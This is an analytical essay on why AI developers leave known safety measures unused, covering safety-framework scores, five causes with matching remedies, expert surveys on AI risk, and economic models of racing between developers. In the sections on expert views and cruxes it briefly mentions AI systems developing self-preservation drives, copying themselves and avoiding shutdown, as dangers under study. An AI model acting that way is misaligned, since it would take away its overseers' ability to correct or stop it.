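# Why AI developers leave safety measures unused, and which remedy fits which cause

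## Why would an AI developer leave a known safety measure unused?

An AI developer is an organisation that builds AI systems. The largest, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. All developers can use safety measures, which are practices that lower the risk from their systems. They can test a model for dangerous abilities before release, filter out requests for criminal uses, protect its weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model) from theft, or let outside auditors inspect their work. Non-adoption is a developer's failure to use an existing safety measure that it could in principle apply.

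Non-adoption matters because preventing a good part of the harm from AI does not require new science. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of the frontier developers, issued a consensus statement after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. They wrote that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, though they later wrote more cautiously of "some" incidents and "likely" prevention. The methods they named were prompting, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and monitoring. On sexual images of children, they called the science comparatively mature and said the difficulty lay in standards, adoption and safeguards that users cannot remove. They added that researchers had predicted some of the year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to mitigate them, but that market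 incentives alone had not been enough.

### What makes a measure "known"

It makes little sense to blame a developer for not using a safety measure that nobody has worked out. The most practical test is whether a competitor already uses it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) came close to measuring this. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will find, assess and contain catastrophic risks. The paper scored twelve companies' frameworks from 0 to 100% on each of 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. An imaginary company that matched the best score any of the twelve earned on each criterion would score 54%.

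Developers could get from 18 to 54 by adopting existing commitments, since someone in the industry has already written down every one that is missing. Closing most of the gap above 54 would require inventing new methods, or at least importing them from elsewhere. The balance between adoption and invention varies by subject. In risk governance, the imaginary company scores 75% against a median of 20%, so most developers are leaving known practices unused. In risk analysis it scores only 39%, and no developer scored even 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate.

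These scores grade written promises. A developer may do more than it publishes, or less, and a well-documented process can still be a bad one. Nor does "known" mean "proven". Take safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Aviation and nuclear engineering have long relied on them, and several leading AI developers now refer to them, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) experts still dispute whether they suit general-purpose AI. A developer that leaves them aside may have a respectable technical reason. The clearer cases of non-adoption are duller than that:

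- At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Twelve did. Six others that had made the promise (01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI) had not done so when Stelling and colleagues made their assessment.
- xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports what it found when it tested a model, although its framework promised to share evaluation results.
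- Only Anthropic describes in any detail a post like that of an executive risk officer. The median score on that criterion is 0%, and seven of the twelve companies also score 0% on internal audit.

Developers can also give up a measure they once promised. In July 2026 the reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their systems approached danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its worries. This is a reason to discount the panel's harsher language, but there is less reason to doubt the finding, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a published policy.

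### Five causes

Outsiders can rarely see why a company left a measure unused. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists evidence gaps on the obstacles companies face in keeping their commitments and on how to get different actors to adopt safeguards. But public documents point to five causes.

One reason is disbelief, the view that the danger a measure guards against is unreal, remote or small. In its framework, Cohere explicitly rejects radiological and nuclear risks, along with the risk of AI systems that act autonomously or copy themselves. Its stated reason, which Stelling and colleagues quote, is that studies of these dangers are immature and often lack a clear account of how the harm would come about. A developer can make this argument about evidence in good faith. A developer that takes the danger seriously but thinks the measure is useless has a different objection.

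Other developers accept that the danger is real but leave a measure unused because of race pressure, which is the loss a developer expects if it adopts a measure and its rivals do not. The weakened pause pledges are the clearest example, since some of the four companies, according to the Future of Life Institute, now make pausing depend on what competitors do. Employees seem to feel the same pressure. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 staff of the four companies asked the US government to help build a plan for slowing AI down, which is a natural request if no company can slow down alone without a significant loss.

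A developer may also leave a measure unused because it takes too much money or time, or lowers performance too much. This burden is called the safety tax, or in much of the literature the alignment tax. Developers who build products on open models, whose weights anyone can download, face it when they add content filters. A closed model that its maker serves over the internet usually comes with some filters built in, but developers using an open model often have to add their own, choosing among tools that duplicate one another and often do not work together. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI, lists this lack of standards as a problem that lengthens development and so raises the cost of safety.

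A safety measure may also go unused because the people who want it don't have the authority to require it. OpenAI's leadership can override the company's Safety Advisory Group, a power the Future of Life Institute recommends removing. The institute also found it unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives. These examples show how a safety team could be overruled when it is right, but they don't show that any particular measure went unused for that reason.

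The last possible reason is a lack of capacity, meaning the staff, skill, tools and infrastructure that a measure requires. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field of AI security, describes developers who lack clear, practical guidance on defences and so cannot reliably judge or install them. It cites a World Economic Forum survey in which 66% of organisations expected AI to affect cybersecurity significantly in the coming year, while 37% had a process for evaluating AI security. The survey covers organisations in general, most of which are far from the frontier of AI development. A shortage of staff is a less plausible explanation at a frontier developer. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, but a company that can afford to train such models can presumably afford to hire one, so the team's absence probably has some other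 cause.

A developer's failure to use a safety measure can have more than one plausible explanation. Mistral, the French developer, was among the six that published no framework. The Future of Life Institute says Mistral's leaders consistently downplay frontier risk, which would make disbelief the cause. But Mistral told Axios that its models are open, so the businesses that use them can build in whatever safety controls their own setting requires. If that is the reason, Mistral does not obviously deny the danger, but thinks those businesses should apply the measure.

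### A condition for adoption

A small inequality shows how the five causes fit together. It is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data. A developer adopts a measure when

w × p × e × H > C + R, provided that A = 1 and K = 1.

The left side is the value the developer places on the harm it expects the measure to avert. The developer's estimate of the probability of harm without the measure is p, and H is the size of the harm in money. The measure removes a fraction e of that probability. Most of the damage from a serious AI accident would fall on other people, so w is the share that the developer treats as its own loss, whether through lawsuits, lost customers or conscience. On the right, C is the direct cost of the measure and R is what the developer would lose to rivals by using it. A is 1 if someone with authority decides for the measure and 0 otherwise. K is 1 if the staff can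 carry it out and 0 otherwise.

Each remedy addresses a different part of this condition. The remedy for race pressure is a common rule, a requirement that binds all competing developers at once, by agreement or by law. A mandate is a common rule imposed by law and backed by penalties.

| Cause | Remedy | What the remedy changes |
|---|---|---|
| Disbelief | Evidence of the danger | Raises p or H, the developer's estimate of how likely or how large the harm is |
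| Race pressure | A common rule, by agreement or mandate | Lowers R, because rivals bear the same burden |
| Safety tax | Cheaper methods | Lowers C |
| Safety team without authority | Governance reform | Moves A from 0 to 1 |
| Lack of capacity | Guidance, tools, training, shared staff | Moves K from 0 to 1 |

An invented example shows why the remedy has to match the cause. Suppose a developer puts the chance of a $10 billion accident at 2%, thinks a measure would halve that chance, and counts 30% of the damage as its own. The measure then saves the developer an expected $30 million. If it costs $10 million directly and $50 million in business lost to rivals, the developer declines. Making the measure free would not change the decision, because the lost business alone exceeds the expected saving. A common rule that cuts the loss to rivals to $5 million would, because the total cost falls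 to $15 million. Evidence would have to more than double the developer's estimate of the danger, and honest evidence will not do that if 2% was about right. Race pressure is therefore the binding constraint, meaning the cause whose removal would change behaviour now when removing the others would not.

Unlike the other terms, A and K are switches. If either is off, it does not matter how far the left side exceeds the right. This is a simplification, because the terms overlap. A rich company can buy capacity, which makes K part of C, whereas a small one may not find the people at any price in the time it has. C and R also overlap. If a filter makes a model slower and customers can switch to a faster one, part of the direct cost becomes business lost to rivals, so a filter that slows the model less may also relieve race pressure.

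The table has no row for two of the variables, e and w. A developer who doubts that a safeguard works has a low e, and the remedy is research on the safeguard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls for more work on how robust safeguards are in practice. The missing row for w is the bigger gap. A developer with a low w might believe in the danger, fear no rival and have a strong safety team, and still leave a measure unused because other people would bear the damage. The same report notes an argument that developers' incentives are poorly aligned with thorough risk assessment. Legal liability raises w, and a mandate penalizes developers who don't adopt the measure, so a mandate can be useful even where competition isn't the problem.

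### Paying the tax or reducing it

A precursor to this scheme appears in a 2019 talk by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, posted as *AI alignment landscape*. Christiano used "alignment" narrowly, to mean building AI systems that try to do what their operators want, and "alignment tax" to mean what developers give up by insisting on it. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. If alignment removes all of the system's performance, a developer must choose between an unaligned system and none. The real tax is presumably somewhere in between.

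Christiano saw two ways to deal with the alignment tax. People could get developers to accept it, by persuading them one at a time or by helping groups of them agree to accept it together. Or researchers could reduce it, by advancing kinds of AI that are easier to align, such as systems whose beliefs a human can read, or by finding ways to align the kinds that developers already build.

In the inequality, persuasion mainly affects the left side, agreement affects R, and technical research affects C. Christiano's split therefore covers three of the five remedies, though it puts persuasion and agreement under one heading. They should be separated because more evidence of danger does little to change a developer that already believes in the danger but fears its competitors. The split has no separate place for authority and capacity because it treats each developer as a single actor that adopts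 a safety measure once it is willing. In practice, a company's safety staff may be willing when its executives are not, or the whole company may be willing but not know how. Scholars of regulation had long sorted rule-breaking firms by motive and competence in much the same way.

The five-way division also covers more kinds of measure than Christiano's diagram. In a comment under *AI alignment landscape*, the researcher Rohin Shah observed that the diagram applies the tax only to alignment, and he expected that dealing with AI's wider effects would also take extra work. Protecting a model's weights or admitting auditors does not make the model better aligned, but developers skip these measures for the same sorts of reasons.

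The finer division is harder to act on, because choosing among five remedies requires some idea of which cause is at work, and developers have few reasons to disclose it. A researcher who finds a less burdensome way to align a model lowers the alignment tax for every developer, without needing to know what happens inside any particular company.

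## What changes the mind of a developer that does not believe in the danger?

The obvious remedy for disbelief is to show the developer that the danger is real, but how to do that depends on why the developer disbelieves. Some people who build AI have never properly encountered the arguments for concern. Others know the arguments and have rejected them. Others find disbelief convenient, because taking the danger seriously would mean losing money, standing or a product launch. All three groups tell outsiders much the same thing, that people exaggerate the risk.

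People who have not met the arguments may only need a good introduction to them. People who have weighed and rejected them need new evidence, preferably of a kind that they agreed beforehand would count. When disbelief is convenient for the developer, evidence may still change its mind, especially if it comes from a source with nothing to gain, but changing what the developer stands to lose, through legal liability or a mandate, may be quicker.

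It helps to tell these cases apart to ask whether the developer can state the case for concern in terms that worried people would accept as fair, and what observation would change its mind. A developer that can't state the case probably hasn't encountered it. One that can state it and name such an observation has probably thought the matter through. If a developer knows the case well but nothing would change its mind, or it asks for more evidence each time some arrives, convenience is the more likely explanation. Cohere does fairly well on this rough test. It complains that studies of autonomous AI are too vague about the harm, which comes close to describing the study that would change its view.

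### Experts who have not met the arguments

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts to find out why some worry about catastrophic risks from AI and others don't. (P(doom) is slang for the probability of a catastrophe from AI.) Their answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always switch off a system that behaves badly, and that others overstate catastrophic risks. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. The clusters group opinions more than people. Field linked two opinions wherever their correlation reached 0.25, which is modest, so many respondents must have held opinions from both clusters.

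The experts also rated how well they knew some basic terms from AI safety. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI system with almost any goal would tend to pursue certain subgoals, such as staying switched on. 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name, and 21% knew it fairly well or well. The less familiar they were with it, the more they tended to say that people overstate catastrophic risks (a correlation of −0.23). The pattern was similar for "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew that term at least fairly well, 15% thought we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

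Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement, but the evidence for this is thin. The correlation of −0.23 between familiarity and scepticism accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. It could also run the other way, since people who worry about AI go and read about it. About a tenth of the respondents were safety researchers, who know the jargon and work on the risks, and they could account for a good part of the correlation. People can also know an argument without knowing the jargon. About 51% of respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge in advanced AI, which is much of what instrumental convergence predicts, although most of them did not know the term.

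Midway through, the survey tested more directly whether reading about the danger changes minds. Each participant read one of four short, randomly assigned passages: the AI researcher Stuart Russell on alignment, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or, as a baseline, a *Wired* article that avoided the subject of catastrophe. Participants rated the same nine statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but too little to distinguish from chance, and the passages hardly differed in their effect. Only 87 people completed this stage, about 22 per passage, so the survey could have detected only a large effect. Five minutes of reading probably does not convert experts, but the survey did not test whether longer study, such as a semester course, would.

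The sample may also be skewed toward people interested in safety, since only about 10% of the 1,090 people Field emailed replied. Most of those emailed had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Two-thirds of respondents were academics and only 16%, about 18 people, worked in industry, so the results are a poor guide to the views of executives who decide whether to release a model. It is hard to believe that people at a frontier developer don't know the arguments, since staff there argue about catastrophe in public. Ignorance is more plausible at a small company that builds on someone else's model.

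The industry respondents agreed more than any other group that people overstate catastrophic risks, averaging 3.57 on a scale from 1 to 5. They also agreed least that safety work slows progress and wastes time, averaging 1.86. If this holds beyond 18 people, developers can doubt catastrophic risks without objecting to safety measures.

### Eight weeks of argument

The best evidence on people who have already weighed the arguments comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. In it, 169 domain experts and "superforecasters" (generalists with a strong record of prediction) estimated the risks from various threats to humanity. The experts were more pessimistic, above all about AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views, even though participants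 had four months and incentives to share their best arguments.

The follow-up was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree investigate the disagreement together. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) and 11 domain experts who were concerned about AI. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the two groups read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and by video. A later version appeared in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. The two groups' medians were as follows.

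| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance of severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

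The gap narrowed a little, almost entirely because the concerned group lowered its estimates, and many participants did not attribute their own change to the project's arguments. The researchers could not explain the remaining disagreement by laziness or misunderstanding, because the sceptics worked more than twice as long as the concerned group and each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

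The table also shows that both groups thought very capable AI was likely this century and gave similar odds of severe harm over a thousand years. Severe harm here includes extinction, large falls in population and very low well-being. The groups disagreed about how long AI would take to far surpass humans in everything that matters, how often AI systems would acquire goals that lead to human extinction, whether killing every last person would remain difficult, and how well society would respond to the danger.

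These disputes rested on different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones. The concerned group also put more weight on theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics thought were a poor guide to the future. A reader who commented on the project's summary suggested that this was partly because anyone who predicts a break with all precedent has to supply a long argument, while a sceptic can point to the historical record. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when there is a good reason for making them.

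The participants also searched for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would shift people's estimates for 2100. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself autonomously and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics, who had not been persuaded by theory, would take such a demonstration seriously. If there were no such finding, the concerned group would worry less. But Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between the median pair.

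Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from evidence, helps explain why one finding changes a sceptic's estimate so little. To get from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence that is about 208 times more likely to appear if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't, and few test results are that decisive.

The study had only 22 participants. The researchers chose them because they disagreed strongly, and staff of the project's funder helped find the concerned group. People in less polarised disputes may be more flexible. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, which covers adversarial collaborations more generally, about 34% of scholars reported that somebody had updated their beliefs, 24% reported no updating, and 41% said it was complicated.

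### When the sceptic may be right

None of this shows that the sceptics were at fault. Their record on AI is mixed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress AI later made on four benchmarks, while domain experts gave 24.6%. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did, and domain experts gave 8.6%. Yet across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy had no significant correlation with their views on long-term risk. A sceptic with this record should be less sure about the pace of AI, but the record gives no such direct reason to expect extinction.

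Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, accepts that AI is advancing fast but doubts that it will bring the largest and fastest transformation in history within a few years, since claims of that size are rarely true. But Williams also holds that none of the sceptical arguments is decisive, and that the best of them show at most that change will be slower and smaller than the enthusiasts expect. Sceptics must therefore allow that the other side could be right, and collective decisions should reflect that possibility.

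A developer that does not believe in the danger needs tests that could provide evidence for or against it. If capable models are found not to copy themselves or resist shutdown, some people should lower their estimates of the danger, and a campaign that collects only alarming results gives a careful sceptic good reason to discount it. But testing for dangerous abilities is itself a safety measure, and a developer that sees no danger has little reason to fund it, so someone else may have to produce the evidence.

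Persuasion also needs to close only part of the gap between 0.12% and 20%, because the condition for adoption only requires the developer's estimate to be high enough to justify the particular measure. For the invented developer that faces a $10 billion accident, a $10 million measure that loses no business to rivals is worth adopting if the developer puts the chance of the accident above about 0.7%.

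Somebody who thinks extinction very unlikely could easily accept that figure for a smaller disaster. In *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a study of the views of 272 experts, 18 of 24 kinds of risk had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years under business as usual. A catastrophe meant at least a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or intangible harm on a comparable scale. Forecasts of the worst outcomes are much lower. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a different panel about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts put an AI catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, and compares these numbers with an estimate of 25% from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic.

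So it makes sense to argue about the specific danger that the measure addresses, since someone who doubts one danger may still fear another. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is more afraid of people who use AI to oppress, hurt and kill other people, and that fear is a strong reason to want misuse filters.

### Disbelief that suits one's interests

It is hard to show that developers disbelieve in the danger because disbelief suits their business. If a stake in AI biased people's forecasts, industry professionals should make different forecasts from everyone else. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), which describes a panel that makes repeated forecasts about AI, found no systematic differences between industry professionals, computer scientists, economists and policy professionals. But that result concerns how fast AI will progress,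 so it doesn't show whether professionals in the industry are biased about the danger, which is also good for business to deny.

People who warn of the danger face the same charge. In *The death of humanity*, published in *Fortune*, Messer (2026) writes that everyone who warns of the end of humanity is selling something. A commenter on the adversarial collaboration argued more gently that safety researchers, if they are right, are among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster loses very little by raising an estimate from 0.1% to 2%. When each side can attribute the other's views to motives, motives are not much use as evidence.

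People can change their minds even about beliefs they have an interest in holding. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier work in which a conversation with an AI system, built around evidence against the person's own conspiracy theory, substantially and durably reduced belief in it. Psychologists had long assumed that such theories resist correction because believers want to believe them. Applied to a developer, this would mean answering the company's stated objection in detail instead of giving general warnings. The analogy is hopeful but loose, because a conspiracy theorist does not usually have investors who depend on the belief.

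### What moved people in 2026

Several people publicly changed their minds in the autumn of 2026, most of them after particular events. On 13 November the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who earlier in the year would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away, announced that it would probably arrive by 2030. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) gives as a main reason AI's rapid progress in mathematics, where it had just solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. Another reason was a report by METR, whose staff had spent three months inside Anthropic. They concluded that the company was progressing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year before, and that its own use of AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

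The source of that finding seems to have mattered as much as its content. Anthropic had already announced in September that its model Claude was leading more than 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *Quickly, There's No Time* that people who revised their forecasts after METR's report should have done so months earlier, based on what the companies had said. Perhaps they should have, but a company that sells AI has a reason to boast about it, and METR had no product to sell. A developer that suspects hype would probably find an outside evaluator with access more convincing than another company announcement.

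Track records changed other people's minds. Bregman (2026), in *Yes, you should panic about AI*, describes agreeing for years with critics who called AI a con, and now argues for listening to the people whose predictions came true. That is sensible for capabilities, but the 2022 tournament does not support extending it to danger, because accuracy there was not associated with any particular view of long-term risk.

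Arguments did change at least one mind. *The Education of a Doomer* (Borretti, 2026) explains, belief by belief, how an AI optimist became extremely concerned. On economics, Borretti had assumed that people without work would live comfortably on a state income, then began to ask why a state would keep paying people who had neither economic nor political power. That step required no incident or benchmark. But Borretti was already absorbed in the subject and chose to think about it at length, unlike someone who spends five minutes reading an assigned passage.

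A jump in capabilities does not necessarily make people more afraid. Patel's change of mind was about timing, and the earlier arrival of very capable AI raises the estimated danger only for someone who already thinks such AI is dangerous. Rosenberg and colleagues found that progress in many capabilities was a weak crux, and that their sceptics would respond to AI systems that seek power or to the development of lethal technologies. Incidents of that kind would be the most persuasive evidence, but the harm would already be done. Demonstrating misbehaviour in a test avoids that harm, but a sceptic can fairly ask whether the test resembled real use.

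These conversions may also change other people's minds. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. This could be conformity or a reasonable use of other people's judgement. Either way, a respected sceptic who changes sides in public is probably more persuasive than another warning from a familiar critic.

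### From changed belief to changed practice

Patel, Bregman and Borretti do not run AI companies, so their changes of mind could alter practice only indirectly. Inside the companies, belief in the danger is already common. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI, a former employer, of gambling with people's lives. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) quotes Coxon as saying that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", and a senior colleague publicly agreed. Franzen reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. Yet Anthropic continued to build frontier models and was one of the four companies that had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause, so disbelief is evidently not the main obstacle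 to safety measures there.

In October OpenAI announced that it would stop training its frontier models on the live internet, citing "significant risks" (AI Forecast Ledger, *The Wire*, 2026). This shows that a perceived danger can change what a company does, but not that anyone at OpenAI changed their mind, since the company may have worried about this danger for some time before it acted.

People who were convinced of the danger mostly asked for everyone to act at once. Days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay calling for cooperation between companies and between countries to pace the development of frontier AI. In November Paul Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen, estimated a one-in-three chance of an AI able to overthrow the government within a year. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarises his recommendation that the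 companies pause further algorithmic progress until they can protect their weights and research secrets from theft.

Such proposals do not require the two camps to agree on the odds. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo gives AI a better than even chance of surpassing every human expert in an intelligence explosion before 2029, while Ege Erdil puts the chance at around 20%. Both agree that the world needs a workable plan at either probability, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if the plan will need a treaty.

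## What helps a developer that fears falling behind its rivals?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an agreement to pause would be very hard to enforce. Race pressure, the R in the condition for adoption, stops such leaders from holding back.

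In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote that exchange and ask why the coordination is so hard. Economists have built several models of the problem, which disagree in ways that affect the choice of remedy.

### Why a firm races toward a danger it believes in

The usual starting point is *Racing to the precipice* (2016), a model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team decides once how much safety to give up for speed, and the first to finish wins. A team that skimps on safety is more likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster. Adding teams, or hostility between them, can increase the danger. Better information about one another's capabilities can also increase it, because a team that knows a rival is close has more reason to sacrifice safety.

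*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how the number of competing firms affects safety. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means a system that performs a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. In the paper's model, each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. When more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

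The model also has a critical number of firms, above which they go on racing even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. An invented example shows how that can be rational. Suppose the winner gains $1 trillion if all goes well, while a catastrophe costs every firm $500 billion whether or not it took part, and the chance of catastrophe is 40%. With two equal firms, each expects 0.5 × 0.6 × 1,000 − 0.4 × 500, or a gain of $100 billion. With four firms, each expects 0.25 × 0.6 × 1,000 − 0.4 × 500, or a loss of $50 billion, and all four would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that drops out while the others carry on expects to lose $200 billion, because it gives up its chance of the prize and remains exposed to the catastrophe. So it stays in. (The example keeps the risk fixed. In the model the risk also rises with the number of firms.)

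This may explain why executives who warn about AI keep investing billions in it, and why some of them ask for regulation. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita points out that a firm can support industry-wide rules out of self-interest, because rules that also bind its rivals reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety.

In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but in a market with few firms it can also make AGI safer, because the firms can put resources into safety as well as speed. Above the critical number of firms, the extra resources increase the danger. Restricting computing power could therefore backfire in a concentrated market. The model also offers some support for a cautious public AI project and for commitments. If one firm can convincingly commit to going slower, its competitors should slow down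 too, and all of them may be better off.

### When self-interested firms hold back

In the two models above, firms choose their strategy once and cannot react to each other. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets them react. Two firms each choose a speed of development between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and can change it at any time. Safety, meaning alignment research and society's preparedness, advances at a fixed speed g, also between 0 and 1. There is no risk as long as neither firm's capabilities are ahead of safety. Once the leading firm's capabilities are ahead, there is a constant threat of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. The firms care only about those profits, not about harm to the public.

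A firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's. The effective hazard is a single number for how risky it is to race ahead of safety, and the firms' behavior depends on how it compares with two cutoffs. Pacing means keeping level with safety. An outcome is stable if neither firm could gain by changing its strategy alone.

| Effective hazard | Stable outcomes | With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 |
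|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only | Above 1 |

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth that the firms get when both race instead of pacing. If the hazard is below that, both firms prefer to race, so an agreement between them would not help. But a hazard low enough for the firms to accept may still be far too high for the public, which is a case for liability or a mandate.

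At intermediate hazard, the problem is coordination. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with an effective hazard of 0.9 and the numbers in the table. Two firms that start level each earn 0.400 in the model's units if both pace forever and 0.345 if both race forever, so both would rather pace. But a firm with a small lead that slows down against a rival determined to race earns only 0.340, because the rival catches up and the race resumes. Neither firm therefore slows down unless it expects the other to slow down in response.

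Above the upper cutoff, the danger is so great that a firm in the lead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so it is no longer stable for both firms to race. The two cutoffs differ because a firm that slows down alone loses the full value of its own progress (α) without the benefit of a slower rival (β).

Faster safety progress and more patient firms both make pacing easier to sustain. But a remedy that would work early may fail later. If capabilities are already far ahead of safety, waiting for safety to catch up would take too long, so the leader races forever even at a level of hazard that would otherwise support pacing.

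All this assumes that each firm can see what the other is doing, but developers have internal models that outsiders don't see for months. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag between developing a model and deploying it. A firm can secretly race until its rival notices, and by then it has a lead that the rival cannot close. With the numbers above and a constant hazard, their formula makes secret racing worth 0.345 if the rival notices immediately, rising towards 0.417 if the rival never notices. Secret racing is worth more than the 0.400 from honest pacing when the lag exceeds about 0.61 time units in their formula. The lag determines whether pacing holds only at intermediate hazard, since pacing fails at low hazard and holds at high hazard whatever the lag. At intermediate hazard, firms can benefit from letting an outside evaluator such as METR track their internal progress, which shortens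 the lag.

This reverses the older result of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which information made the race more dangerous. Teams in their model could use it only to decide how much safety to sacrifice, whereas firms that can react to each other can use it to reward restraint. *Racing to Ruin*, which treats stopping as irreversible, finds a more mixed result. If firms have little trust that their rivals are rational, every outcome ends in disaster. With moderate trust, faster detection can at first make matters worse, because each firm would like to stop second and now loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. Detection supports stopping again only once it is fast enough.

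### Whether evidence of danger slows a race

If the hazard determines which outcomes are stable, evidence of danger can reduce race pressure as well as disbelief. In the example, evidence that raises both firms' estimates from 0.4 to 0.7 makes pacing newly possible, and evidence that raises them above 1 makes mutual racing unstable. In the condition for adoption, p and R are then linked, because a developer loses less by being careful if its rivals are frightened too. This works only if the rivals see the evidence and believe it, because if a private finding alarms only one developer, that developer faces the same race as before.

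Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes instead that the prospect of a catastrophe that hurts every competitor equally does not deter racing, whatever its size. Such a catastrophe adds the same cost to racing as to dropping out. In the four-firm example, racing costs a firm $50 billion on average and dropping out costs $200 billion, so racing is better by $150 billion. If the catastrophe cost each firm $1 trillion, the figures would be $250 billion and $400 billion, and racing would still be better by $150 billion. In Tan's model, a larger catastrophe even widens the "suicide region", the range of conditions in which competitors deploy although they expect to lose by it.

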